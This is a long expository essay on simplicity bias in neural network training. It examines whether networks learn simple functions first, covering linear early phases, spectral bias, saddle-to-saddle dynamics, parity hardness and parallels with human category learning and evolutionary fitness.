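Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern continues beyond linear classifiers, through a series of increasingly complex functions. Each would account for the network's success up to some point in training, after which the amount it explains would level off. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, which it did with over 90 percent accuracy. They compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers.

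The two-layer network explained 0.68 of the large network's information at the point where their performance matched, compared with 0.20 for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The figures were 0.72 and 0.31 for four layers, and 0.72 and 0.40 for six. The gap narrowed with depth, from 0.48 to 0.41 to 0.32, and the phases were also less distinct for four and six layers. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that their training method may not have found the best small network, or that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

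Nakkiran and colleagues' choice of comparison classifiers raises a further problem. They trained the small networks to reproduce the fully trained large network's answers instead of the true labels, which gave the small networks a reason to resemble it that the random classifier lacked. The linear classifier for the same task has a similar advantage. Many linear classifiers reach about 58 percent on that task, and they picked one by training it to copy the network's answers at T₀. But they measured the overlap on test images, so copying the answers on the training images could not by itself produce a high share. A linear classifier that matches the network that well had to exist. For the other three tasks, they trained the linear classifier on the true labels alone and the shares were just as high, so the linear result doesn't depend on this choice.

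The random baseline has a weakness on every task because its mistakes fall on images at random, while those of real classifiers don't. As the previous section described, the same images tend to be easy for networks of different designs. A linear classifier and an early network might therefore make similar mistakes because some images are easy for almost any learner, rather than because the early network computes a nearly linear function. A stricter test, which Nakkiran and colleagues did not run, would compare the linear classifier with an equally accurate nonlinear one trained on the same data.

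### Why early learning is nearly linear

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that a network with one hidden layer gives almost the same outputs early in training as a linear model trained in the same way. This is a stronger result than showing that the two make the same mistakes, because their outputs also change in nearly the same way from step to step.

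When a linear model is trained on an input x′, its answer on another input x changes in proportion to the error on x′ and to the dot product x·x′. For small updates, a network's answers change in approximately the same way, except that a different function of the two inputs, the *neural tangent kernel*, replaces x·x′. If this kernel is close to that of a linear model, the network will learn much as the linear model does.

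Hu and colleagues assume that each input has a large number d of entries and comes from a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell-shaped one. All inputs then have nearly the same length, and any two are nearly at right angles, so x·x′/d is close to 0. The kernel is a smooth function of x·x′/d, and a smooth function is nearly a straight line close to any one point. For almost all pairs of inputs, the kernel is therefore close to a constant plus a multiple of x·x′, which is the kernel of a linear model with a constant term. Hu and colleagues show that the remaining curvature is too small to matter, even as the weights begin to move.

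The agreement lasts for a number of steps proportional to d log d divided by the learning rate. If the inputs vary by comparable amounts in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to get close to its best solution. The network needs somewhat more than d hidden units, which can be far fewer than the number of training examples. Theorems of this type often require networks so wide that they never learn anything beyond what the kernel allows, but a network of this width can still become nonlinear later.

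If the output layer is trained as well, the matching model needs an extra input that depends on the length of x, which is not a linear function of x. Lengths barely vary under the theorem's assumptions, so this input usually has little effect. But it made a clear difference when Hu and colleagues trained a network on a target that depended on length.

The theorem's only assumption about the labels is that they are bounded, so it also covers labels with no linear pattern, such as parity. It implies that the network makes hardly any progress on parity during this period. Theodosis sketches a proof that parity can stay hard to learn for much longer. When the label is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically exponentially small in d, so gradient-based training needs exponentially many steps whatever the network's design. Parity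 of three bits out of seven is still learnable, because there are few subsets to tell apart.

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on 20,000 synthetic examples with 50 inputs each. The losses of the network and its linear counterpart were indistinguishable for 1,000 steps, after which only the network kept improving. Their outputs also matched on individual test examples, and the match improved as the number of inputs grew. Hu and colleagues then trained two networks that the theorem doesn't cover, each with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model for about 1,000 steps.

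This account explains the linear phase by the geometry of the inputs and the network's state at the start of training. It does not depend on description length, which is why the first-bit rule benefits from the linear phase while the parity rule, which is almost as short, does not.

### Dependence on the encoding

Whether a rule is linear depends on how the inputs are encoded, so the claim that networks learn linear functions first is about a task together with its encoding. Suppose we write the bits of the seven-bit strings as +1 and −1 and add an eighth input equal to the product of the first three. The new input adds no information, because we can compute it from the others, but it makes the parity of those three bits a linear rule that a network can learn as easily as the first-bit rule.

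The scale of an input also affects how fast a network learns from it. If we multiply one input by 10, each update changes its weight by 10 times as much, and the weight's effect on the answer is also 10 times as large, so the network learns from that input 100 times as fast. Hacohen (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved a more general effect for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step. These networks learn faster along the directions in which the data vary most. Experiments showed the same effect in nonlinear networks, mainly early in training. Hacohen also found that this bias and simplicity bias can occur separately and affect the learning order in different ways. Even within an early linear phase, a network can therefore learn some directions before others because the data vary more along them.

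### Evidence from other comparisons

Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, compared deep networks with nonlinear classical models, either a support vector machine that can learn curved boundaries or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. After every update, they divided the deep network's accuracy on the test images that the classical model got right by its accuracy on those the classical model got wrong.

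The ratio of accuracies began at 1, because an untrained network only guesses. It rose to a sharp peak, sometimes within a fifth of the first epoch, then fell slowly to a final value above 1. This happened with both classical models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the ratio must shrink as both accuracies approach 100 percent. The early peak is better evidence that deep networks first learn what classical models can learn.

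Neither classical model is linear, so these results support a broader claim than that networks learn linear functions first. They also strengthen the objection to the random baseline, since several different simple learners share mistakes with an early network. Mangalam and Prabhu also found that, on both CIFAR data sets, the fully trained deep network misclassified some images that the classical model got right.

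Later work has found the linear phase in other settings. In an experiment in *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024), a network trained on MNIST first matched the classification error of the best linear model, while its squared error stayed as high as if it always output 0. The network's weights were still tiny, so its outputs were too, but it already predicted the same classes as the linear model. The squared error then fell to the linear model's level, and both errors stayed there for a time before falling further. The paper studies networks that are close to linear, where such a phase is less surprising than elsewhere.

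*Disentangling Feature Structure* (2025) analyzes a theoretical model of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model's data have one component that a linear boundary can separate and one that it can't. The paper proves that by the end of the first stage of training, the network has learned the linear component, while its loss on the nonlinear one is still close to log 2, the loss from giving two labels equal probability. The proof assumes this division in the data, so it doesn't show how far real text divides this way.

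None of this work identifies the measure of complexity that rises during training. Nakkiran and colleagues say that the correct measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the design of the network and even the starting weights. A measure could take all of these into account, but researchers would have to define it for each setting before training began. Until they do, "increasing complexity" has a definite meaning only for the series of comparison models that a researcher picks.

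## Is it circular to define simplicity by learning order?

The claim that gradient descent learns simple functions first becomes circular if we define the complexity of a function f as T(f), the number of steps gradient descent takes to learn it. The claim then means only that gradient descent learns first whatever it learns first. If a network learned parity before the first-bit rule, parity would count as the simpler rule, so no experiment could contradict the claim. The definition is appealing because nobody has settled which measure of complexity rises during training, and T(f) is easy to apply and fits the habit of calling early-learned examples simple.

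The claim that networks learn simple functions first is circular exactly when the same training runs both define simplicity and test the claim. Suppose instead that we measure each function's learning time T by training a separate network on it, and then claim that a network trained on data that two functions fit equally well will settle on the one with the smaller T. The network might settle on the other function, so this claim could be false. It is still only a claim about learning times in two kinds of experiment.

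*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar objection to another explanation of generalization, the volume hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, functions that generalize take up a large share of the space of possible weights, so training is likely to find one. The paper calls this "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because whether a function generalizes depends on the test data and not on the training set alone. It prefers to explain generalization by a bias toward simple functions, which it describes as structured and compressible. That description matters because the explanation would be circular too if "simple" meant only "probable under random weights".

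### Three meanings of "simple"

Learning time can serve as a definition of simplicity. The best argument for this is that the alternatives are also relative. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a function's description can be short in one encoding and long in another, and neither encoding is more correct. Unlike description length, learning time can be measured, and it comes from the process that we want to understand. But under this definition, simplicity can't explain why the network learned something early.

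Simplicity can also be relative to a learner, just as description length is relative to a programming language. On this view, parity is complex for a network given the seven bits and simple for one also given the product of the first three. The view is informative if a ranking of functions taken from one learner predicts the order in which another learns them.

Learning time can depend more on the choice of learner than program length does on the choice of programming language. Translating a program from one general-purpose language into another adds at most the length of the translator, a fixed amount that matters little for long programs. The difference in learning time between two learners can grow without bound as the problem gets larger. To learn the parity of an unknown subset of d bits, gradient-based training needs a number of steps exponential in d, while solving linear equations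 takes little computation and a number of examples proportional to d.

Finally, simplicity can be *measured independently*, with one of the a priori measures. The main argument for this option is that it makes the claim about learning order falsifiable. For example, the description-length theory in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts that learners should move from simple but misleading shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows. Neural networks could have failed to match the best compressors, but on a partly synthetic benchmark they went through the same sequence of solutions. However, this result concerns the amount of training data rather than the time within one training run.

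An independent measure protects against circularity only if researchers choose it before they see the learning order. If five unrelated measures each ranked three patterns at random, the chance that at least one would match the observed order would be 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 percent. Real measures are correlated, which lowers that figure, but picking the best match afterwards would still make the evidence look stronger than it is.

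### Where the empirical content goes

Researchers usually want simplicity bias to explain why networks generalize. With learning time as the definition, the explanation has two premises:

1. Gradient descent favors the functions that it learns quickly.
2. The functions that people want networks to learn are ones that gradient descent learns quickly.

Premise 1 is now true by definition, or close to it, so all the empirical content is in premise 2. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no rules on seven bits, and most of them have no pattern that would help a network. The definition of T doesn't imply that the rule for telling cats from ships has such a pattern.

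The random-label experiment also shows that T must be defined carefully. Zhang and colleagues' network took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. The number of steps needed to fit the training set therefore hardly distinguishes a real target from noise, even though only the network trained on true labels generalizes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to support premise 2 for simplicity in general. One is to assume that the world is simple. They find such a general assumption hard to believe, and they add that the success of machine learning can't both be our evidence for it and be explained by it. Another is to argue that people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.

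A more modest option is to defend the premise one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on images because images have particular statistical regularities that such networks are suited to finding. Teney and colleagues trace the simplicity bias to ReLUs and find that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. This approach seems the most promising because it allows the premise to be true for photographs and false for spreadsheets. It also means that "networks generalize because they prefer simple functions" is at best shorthand for a different explanation in each domain.

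### Four conditions

Learning order can still be evidence about simplicity in the independent sense if it meets four conditions. Each condition rules out another reason the order could match a complexity ranking.

1. *Researchers fix the complexity ranking before training.* They choose both the measure and the encoding of the inputs, since changing the encoding can turn parity into a linear rule.
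2. *The order recurs across learners.* An order found in only one design of network may describe that design.
3. *The order predicts something that played no part in defining it*, such as accuracy on held-out data or the behavior of a different network.
4. *The order persists when frequency and signal strength are equal.* Signal strength is how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with the target in the training data. Without this condition, the order might only show what is common, as Biderman and colleagues suspect.

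The last condition should be that the whole patterns match in strength. Parity determines the label completely, so as a whole pattern it has the strongest possible signal, but no single bit correlates with the label. Requiring every input to correlate equally with the label would remove the difference between a linear rule and parity that we wanted to study.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that experiments can come close to this. Its data contain one simple feature and several complex ones, each of which predicts the label perfectly. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, randomizing the simple feature after training reduced accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the complex features left classification perfect. These experiments tested which features a trained network uses, not the order in which it learns them.

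The table applies the conditions to the two kinds of evidence covered so far.

| Condition | Scores for single examples | Comparison with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking fixed before training | Not met: the scores come from trained networks, and pixel distances barely track the C-score | Mostly met: linear functions count as simple in advance, but Nakkiran and colleagues chose some comparison classifiers by fitting them to the network |
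| Order recurs across learners | Met for similar image networks, not for AdaBoost | Partly met: fully connected and convolutional networks agree |
| Order predicts something else | Met: learning speed predicts held-out accuracy | Partly met: Hu and colleagues' theorem predicts how long the linear phase lasts |
| Order persists at equal frequency and signal strength | Mostly not met: differences shrank when Jiang and colleagues made the groups equal in size | Not tested |

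The example scores are good evidence that learning order carries information. It predicts how well the rest of the data set supports an example, which is a different property from the simplicity of a function. Even complete agreement among the scores would not show that learning order measures simplicity, because none of them starts from a complexity ranking.

The linear comparison is less circular because linear functions are simple by several a priori measures, but it can confound simplicity with signal strength. Nakkiran and colleagues' synthetic task adds a linear term, w·x, to a sine term. If the direction w has length 1, the linear term has a standard deviation of 1, and the sine term's is always below 0.71. The linear pattern is then both stronger and simpler, so we can't tell from this task which property made the network learn it first. Scaling up the sine term until it was the stronger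 of the two would help to separate these explanations.

### Difficulty in human category learning

Psychologists met the same problem when they asked why people find some categories harder to learn than others. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced the standard test in 1961. People learn to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects differ in three features, such as size, shape and shading, each with two possible values. Apart from symmetries, there are six ways to make the split. Type I depends on one feature, like the first-bit rule, and Type VI is the parity of all three.

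In 2000, Feldman compared difficulty with a measure that doesn't involve a learner, the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest logical formula for the category. In these formulas, a means "the first feature is 1", a′ means "the first feature is 0", and b and c are used the same way for the second and third features. Type I needs one mention. Type II, in which an object belongs to A when its first two features match, is ab + a′b′ and needs four. Parity can be written as a(bc + b′c′) + a′(bc′ + b′c) and needs ten.

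Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, review how well logical complexity predicts learning order. When adults sort objects whose features are easy to tell apart, they find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, then Type VI, as logical complexity predicts. But when the features are hard to tell apart, such as hue, brightness and saturation, the order is I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which logical complexity doesn't predict. Four rhesus monkeys and children aged three, five and eight also found Type II harder than the intermediate types they were tested on, although those studies don't establish the whole order.

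Pape and colleagues propose a measure based on entropy instead. It adds up the uncertainty about the category, in bits, that remains when a learner knows n of the three features, for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. One version uses the most informative set of n features, and the other averages over all sets of that size. In Type II, knowing no features or any single feature leaves 1 bit. Knowing the two that matter leaves 0 bits, but knowing either of the other pairs leaves 1. The total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for the best sets and 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 2.67 for the average.

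| Type | Best sets | Average over sets | Objects in category A |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.00 | 2.00 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| II | 2.00 | 2.67 | 000, 001, 110, 111 |
| III | 2.31 | 2.37 | 000, 001, 010, 101 |
| IV | 2.31 | 2.31 | 000, 001, 010, 100 |
| V | 2.31 | 2.60 | 000, 001, 010, 111 |
| VI | 3.00 | 3.00 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |

The best-set version gives the adults' order, and the average version gives the other order. Pape and colleagues suggest that adults can pick out the features that matter when they see them separately, and that other learners can't.

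The comparison with logical complexity was a proper test, because anyone can count the variable mentions in a formula without watching a person learn, and the measure failed for some learners. But even an independent measure depends on choices, such as how to shorten the formulas. Feldman's heuristics rank Type III as more complex than Type II, although Type III can be written as a′c′ + b′c, which has four variable mentions, the same number as Type II.

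The entropy measure fits better partly because Pape and colleagues already knew both learning orders and could choose the version of the measure that suited each learner. It therefore describes simplicity relative to a learner. When they compared it with data on how adults learn a wider range of categories, it fitted much better than formula length for categories of four objects out of sixteen, but worse for three other groups. Their predictions for learners who can't separate the features were still untested beyond the original six types.

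The second order is roughly what we would expect from a network in its linear phase. A weighted sum of features can compute Type IV, in which objects with at most one feature equal to 1 belong to A. No single feature helps predict which objects belong to A in Type II, just as no single bit helps predict parity. A network trained on the three features would therefore probably learn Type II late, even though its formula is short.

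*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows that networks at first learn only how often each output occurs, and notes that people also prefer simple functions. Agreement between people and networks would be stronger evidence than agreement between two image networks, though it could also come from a shared sensitivity to frequency.

### "Survival of the fittest"

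Evolutionary biology has faced a very similar complaint about the idea that "the fittest survive," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Herbert Spencer. If "the fittest" are just the organisms that survive and reproduce, the slogan means only that survivors survive. *fitness as a function* (1986) describes the repeated charge that natural selection therefore has no empirical content.

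Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, replied by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency that an organism has even if it never shows it, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Fitness then depends on how many offspring an organism is expected to have in its environment, not how many it actually has. A well-camouflaged moth can therefore be fit even if it dies in a forest fire before breeding.

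We can likewise define the learning time T(f) as the expected number of steps needed to learn f, over many random starts and orders of examples. A function with a low expected time can still be learned late in a particular run. Hacohen and colleagues' accessibility score already averages over networks, and Kwok and colleagues found that a few runs can give a misleading rank for a single image.

Defining simplicity by expected learning time keeps the claim from being strictly true by definition, but it doesn't explain why the expected time is low, and neither does averaging over more runs. Biologists explain fitness by traits such as camouflage, which they can identify without counting offspring and whose effect on survival they can test. The equivalent for networks would be a property of the function, such as low frequency or a small number of linear pieces, together with an account of how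 it speeds up learning.

The blog post *tautology 3 the problem spreads* lists questions that followed the propensity reply, such as how to identify expected fitness and how a disposition can cause anything. Some philosophers concluded that the principle is a tautology after all, covering many different things that happen to make organisms fit.

That last worry is more serious for learning order. A network may learn one pattern early because it is common, another because its inputs have a large scale, and a third because it is linear. Biologists can accept the equivalent for fitness, since they don't claim that a fit moth and a fit oak share one underlying trait. But the claim that networks learn simple functions first implies that early-learned functions share some property besides being learned early, and it is wrong if they don't.

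### Cheap improvements and short descriptions

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research training program, offers a rival account of which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Each update follows the slope of the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, on the current batch. The post therefore describes gradient descent as a greedy search that takes the easiest available improvement at each stage and builds on it. On this account, the result is a collection of *circuits*, groups of weights that each carry out part of the task, and the search may miss a shorter solution.

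The post illustrates this by comparing the search to guessing parameters, where each guess has an even chance of being right. A circuit with 10 parameters then takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 guesses to find. Two such circuits take about 2,048 if each one lowers the loss by itself, because the search can then keep the first while it looks for the second. An indivisible solution with 20 parameters takes 2²⁰, or more than a million. Even an indivisible solution with 15 parameters takes 32,768, so the search would find the pair of circuits sooner, although the pair has the longer description.

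Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers only illustrate how much partial progress helps. Similarly, for the seven-bit strings, a weighted vote with a different arbitrary weight for each bit has a longer description than parity, which fits in one line. But each bit in the vote lowers the loss separately, which doesn't happen with parity, and a network can learn the whole vote in its linear phase.

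The post predicts that a network will often learn several solutions to the same task if they are about equally complex. To test this, its researchers made images that each combined a handwritten digit with one of ten kinds of pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so either one was enough to classify the image. The researchers designed the two tasks to need roughly the same number of effective parameters, about 100. The network learned both at similar rates, in separate parts that the researchers could disable one at a time.

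Learning a second solution can lower the loss even when the first works well. Suppose that each solution identifies 90 percent of images with certainty and guesses among ten classes on the rest. Its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. If the two solutions fail on unrelated images, both fail on only 1 percent, and the loss falls to 0.023. A search for the shortest adequate rule would be less likely to keep both.

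This seems to conflict with *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where networks ignored every feature except the simplest. At least two explanations could reconcile them. First, the post's prediction covers only solutions of comparable complexity, and the paper's experiments deliberately made one feature simpler. Second, the simple feature predicted every label, so once a network had learned it, there may have been little loss left for the complex features to reduce. An experiment with features of unequal complexity, none of them perfectly predictive, would help decide between these explanations.

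The greedy account can become circular in the same way. If "low-hanging" means only "picked first", then it is true by definition that gradient descent picks the low-hanging fruit first. The post partly avoids this by counting parameters and measuring how much each circuit reduces the loss. But it also says that solutions must have comparable complexity "in a suitable SGD sense", and that ease of learning depends on the shape of the loss around a solution as well as on the parameter count. These additions are plausible, but they need definitions that researchers can apply before training.

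Some evidence also goes against the simplest form of the account. In a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face, circuits tended to form one after another, but two or three often formed at about the same time. A purely greedy search that finds circuits independently would rarely produce this pattern. The post acknowledges the difficulty and leaves a statistical analysis of the timing to later work.

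## What solvable models predict about learning order

For a simple enough network, researchers can work out on paper what gradient descent will learn and when. This gives them a definition of "easy" that applies before training begins, which the greedy account of training lacked. Four such theories give formulas for learning order. They make different assumptions about the network and its data, and each defines simplicity differently.

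### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe learning in a network with a hidden layer but no nonlinear step. This network can compute only linear functions, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Its learning is more complicated, since each layer's updates depend on the weights of the other.

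These models assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then determines everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into *components*. Each component pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s, or signal strength, measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data.

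From suitable starting weights, the components don't interfere with each other. Each has a weight a from its input pattern to the hidden layer and a weight b from there to its output pattern. The product u = ab is the network's current version of the component, and learning is complete when u reaches s. For a small learning rate, gradient descent follows

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

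where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The growth of u is proportional to u itself, so a component that starts near zero hardly changes for a long time and then rises quickly. Solving the equation gives the time at which u reaches half of s from a starting value u₀:

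t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from 0.001, the network learns half of the strong one after (τ/8) ln 3999 = 1.04τ and half of the weak one after (τ/2) ln 999 = 3.45τ. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the component's strength. The weak component takes 3.3 times as long rather than 4 because the strong one has further to grow from the same start, so its logarithm is slightly larger.

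| Time, in units of τ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of strength 4 | 0.001 | 1.71 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Component of strength 1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Remaining error, ½(4 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)² | 8.5 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

At time 2τ the network has learned all of the strong component and 5 percent of the weak one. Its rank, the measure of complexity that suits a linear network, has risen from 0 to about 1 and will later reach 2. The learned function therefore grows more complex during training. But each component has rank 1, so neither is simpler than the other. The network learns the strong one first only because the data support it more strongly, and swapping the two strengths would reverse the order.

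The hidden layer makes the time to learn a component depend on its strength. Without a hidden layer, each component obeys τ du/dt = s − u, and the network learns half of every component by time 0.69τ, whatever its strength s. Both networks can compute the same functions, but when trained on the same data, only the one with a hidden layer learns them in stages.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features that they generated from a branching tree of categories. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, and a network with nonlinear hidden units behaved similarly. They note that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

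### Spectral bias

A nonlinear network can learn a weak pattern before a strong one. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. In one version all the waves had the same amplitude, and in another the amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first in both versions.

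The neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one input changes the answer on another, offers an explanation. In an extremely wide network the weights hardly move, so the kernel stays almost fixed throughout training. Mathematicians can then write the error as a sum of patterns, the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, that shrink independently of one another. After t steps with learning rate η, the share of the original error that remains along pattern i is

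(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ,

where λᵢ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. The height of the pattern in the target doesn't appear in this expression. A wave ten times as high starts with ten times the error but loses it at the same percentage rate.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenfunctions are then ordinary sine and cosine waves. For a wave that completes k cycles around the circle, where k is even, the eigenvalue is

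λ = (k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²),

which falls off like 1/k². This gives 0.0077 for frequency 4 and 0.00052 for frequency 14, a ratio of about 15. By the time the network has removed 95 percent of the error on the slow wave, 81 percent of the error on the fast one is still there.

To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one frequency at a time until the error fell to 5 percent of its initial value. The number of steps grew as k to the power 1.94 for the network they had analyzed, and as k to the powers 1.94 and 2.11 for two much deeper networks that the theory doesn't cover. On the surface of a sphere, the time grew roughly as k³, again as predicted. But the formula poorly predicts the size of the gap in any one run. When they trained a network on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14, it fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs but took about 22,000, or 440 times as many,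 to fit the whole function.

Here, simple means low-frequency, a notion that predates neural networks, but learning order also depends on how dense the data are. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, extended the analysis to data of uneven density. On a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency k near a given point is of order k² divided by the data density there. A wave of frequency 8 in one region should therefore take about as long to learn as a wave of frequency 4 in a region where the data are a quarter as dense. Biderman and colleagues suspected that networks favor what occurs often, and this theory includes that effect, at least for inputs. Density matters in practice because most training sets are highly clustered, as *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out.

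Learning order also depends on the design of the network. Hidden units usually have a *bias term*, a constant added to the weighted sum. In the 2019 paper, Basri and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms can't represent odd frequencies of 3 or more. In training, such networks made no significant progress on a wave of frequency 3, although they learned one of frequency 4. A measure based on frequency alone would rank frequency 3 as simpler.

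Rahaman and colleagues found that networks also learn high frequencies more easily when the inputs lie along a complicated curve or surface within the input space. A function can change rapidly along a winding curve while changing slowly across the space around it. A function's frequency, like its linearity, therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

The kernel theory describes networks whose weights hardly change, while a different theory covers networks whose weights start small and change a lot. The loss of these networks often stays flat for a long time, drops sharply and flattens again, as it does for the two components in the table above. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains these plateaus for a broad class of networks.

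A *fixed point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there. It is a *saddle* if the loss falls in some direction away from it. Training slows near a saddle, so the loss plateaus. In the two-component example, one saddle has both components at zero, and another has the strong component fully learned and the weak one at zero.

A small network's fixed points reappear in larger networks. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit has reached its best possible setting, with an output weight of 2. Replacing the unit with two copies of itself whose output weights are 0.5 and 1.5 leaves the network's function unchanged. The gradient on each copy is zero because it is equal or proportional to the gradient on the original unit, which was zero. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a fixed point of the two-unit network and, by the same argument,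 of every wider network. Under mild conditions it is a saddle in these wider networks, since the extra units could lower the loss if they became different.

Gradient descent also preserves such duplicates, because two units with identical weights receive identical updates. In a ReLU network, units whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay in proportion, and in a linear network every linear dependence among units persists. A region of weight settings that training never leaves once it has entered is called an *invariant manifold*. On such a manifold, a network with 100 hidden units may have only one or two effective units.

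Training from small weights can then proceed in steps. The network leaves a saddle with h effective units, stays close to an invariant manifold with one or a few more units, and approaches the next saddle. Complexity here is the number of effective units, which is the rank in linear networks and the number of creases in ReLU networks. In convolutional networks, it is the number of kernels, the small pattern detectors that slide across an image. In attention-based networks, it is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words.

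Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two mechanisms that keep training close to these manifolds, one from the data and one from the starting weights. The data mechanism applies when a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights. The weights then grow along each component in proportion to e^(st), where s is the component's strength and t is training time, so they grow faster along stronger components. With strengths 4 and 1 and starting weights of 0.001, the weights along the weak component have reached only 0.001^(3/4), or about 0.006, when those along the strong one reach 1. All units align with the strong component together, which leaves the network with one effective unit.

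When the output is quadratic in those weights, as in a simplified form of attention, small random differences at the start determine which unit develops first instead. The simplest equation with this behavior is dv/dt = v², which has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.04.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations:

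| Change | Linear fully connected network | Simplified attention |
|---|---|---|
| Make all component strengths equal | Only the plateau at the start remains, and the network learns all components together | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Add more units | Little effect | Plateaus shorten |

The first row is the clearest evidence on whether strength or complexity drives the order. In the linear network, making the strengths equal removes the order, and the function goes from rank 0 to full rank in one step. The gradual growth in complexity therefore came from unequal strengths. In the attention model, learning still happens in stages when the strengths are equal, because the starting weights differ.

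The theory's results about fixed points and invariant manifolds hold for deep networks, but its analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer linear and quadratic networks. For ReLU networks, the evidence that training goes from saddle to saddle comes from simulations. Large random starting weights lie far from the relevant manifolds and generally don't produce the stages. Tanh networks probably do not produce them either, because weights that start proportional do not stay proportional.

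### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

Three ReLUs are enough to compute the parity of three bits whether the input has seven bits or a thousand, but learning it gets harder as the input gets longer, because training has to find which three bits to use.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much of that information the gradient contains. With squared error, the gradient for one weight is the average over inputs of

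(p(x) − h(x)) g(x),

where p is the network's answer, h is the target, and g is the rate at which the answer changes with that weight. The target affects the gradient only through the average of h times g. If we write answers as +1 and −1, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their product averages to zero. In the geometry of functions, they are perpendicular. The function g can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once, just as an arrow of fixed length can't have a large component along each of a thousand axes. If the target is one of N parities chosen at random, the part of the gradient that depends on the choice has an average squared size of at most

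G²/N,

where G² bounds the average squared size of the network's rates of change.

If the parity can involve any subset of d bits, N is 2^d, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. In an experiment with random subsets and a hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. If the subset must have three bits, N is 35 for strings of seven bits and about 166 million for strings of 1,000.

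Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that parity is difficult to learn because the subset of bits is unknown. A suitably designed network can learn the parity of all the bits. A weak gradient also does not prove that learning is impossible. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on random inputs. An earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectures that gradient descent could learn random parities efficiently from carefully prepared starting weights. The claim that parity is hard is best understood as applying to ordinary networks with ordinary random starting weights.

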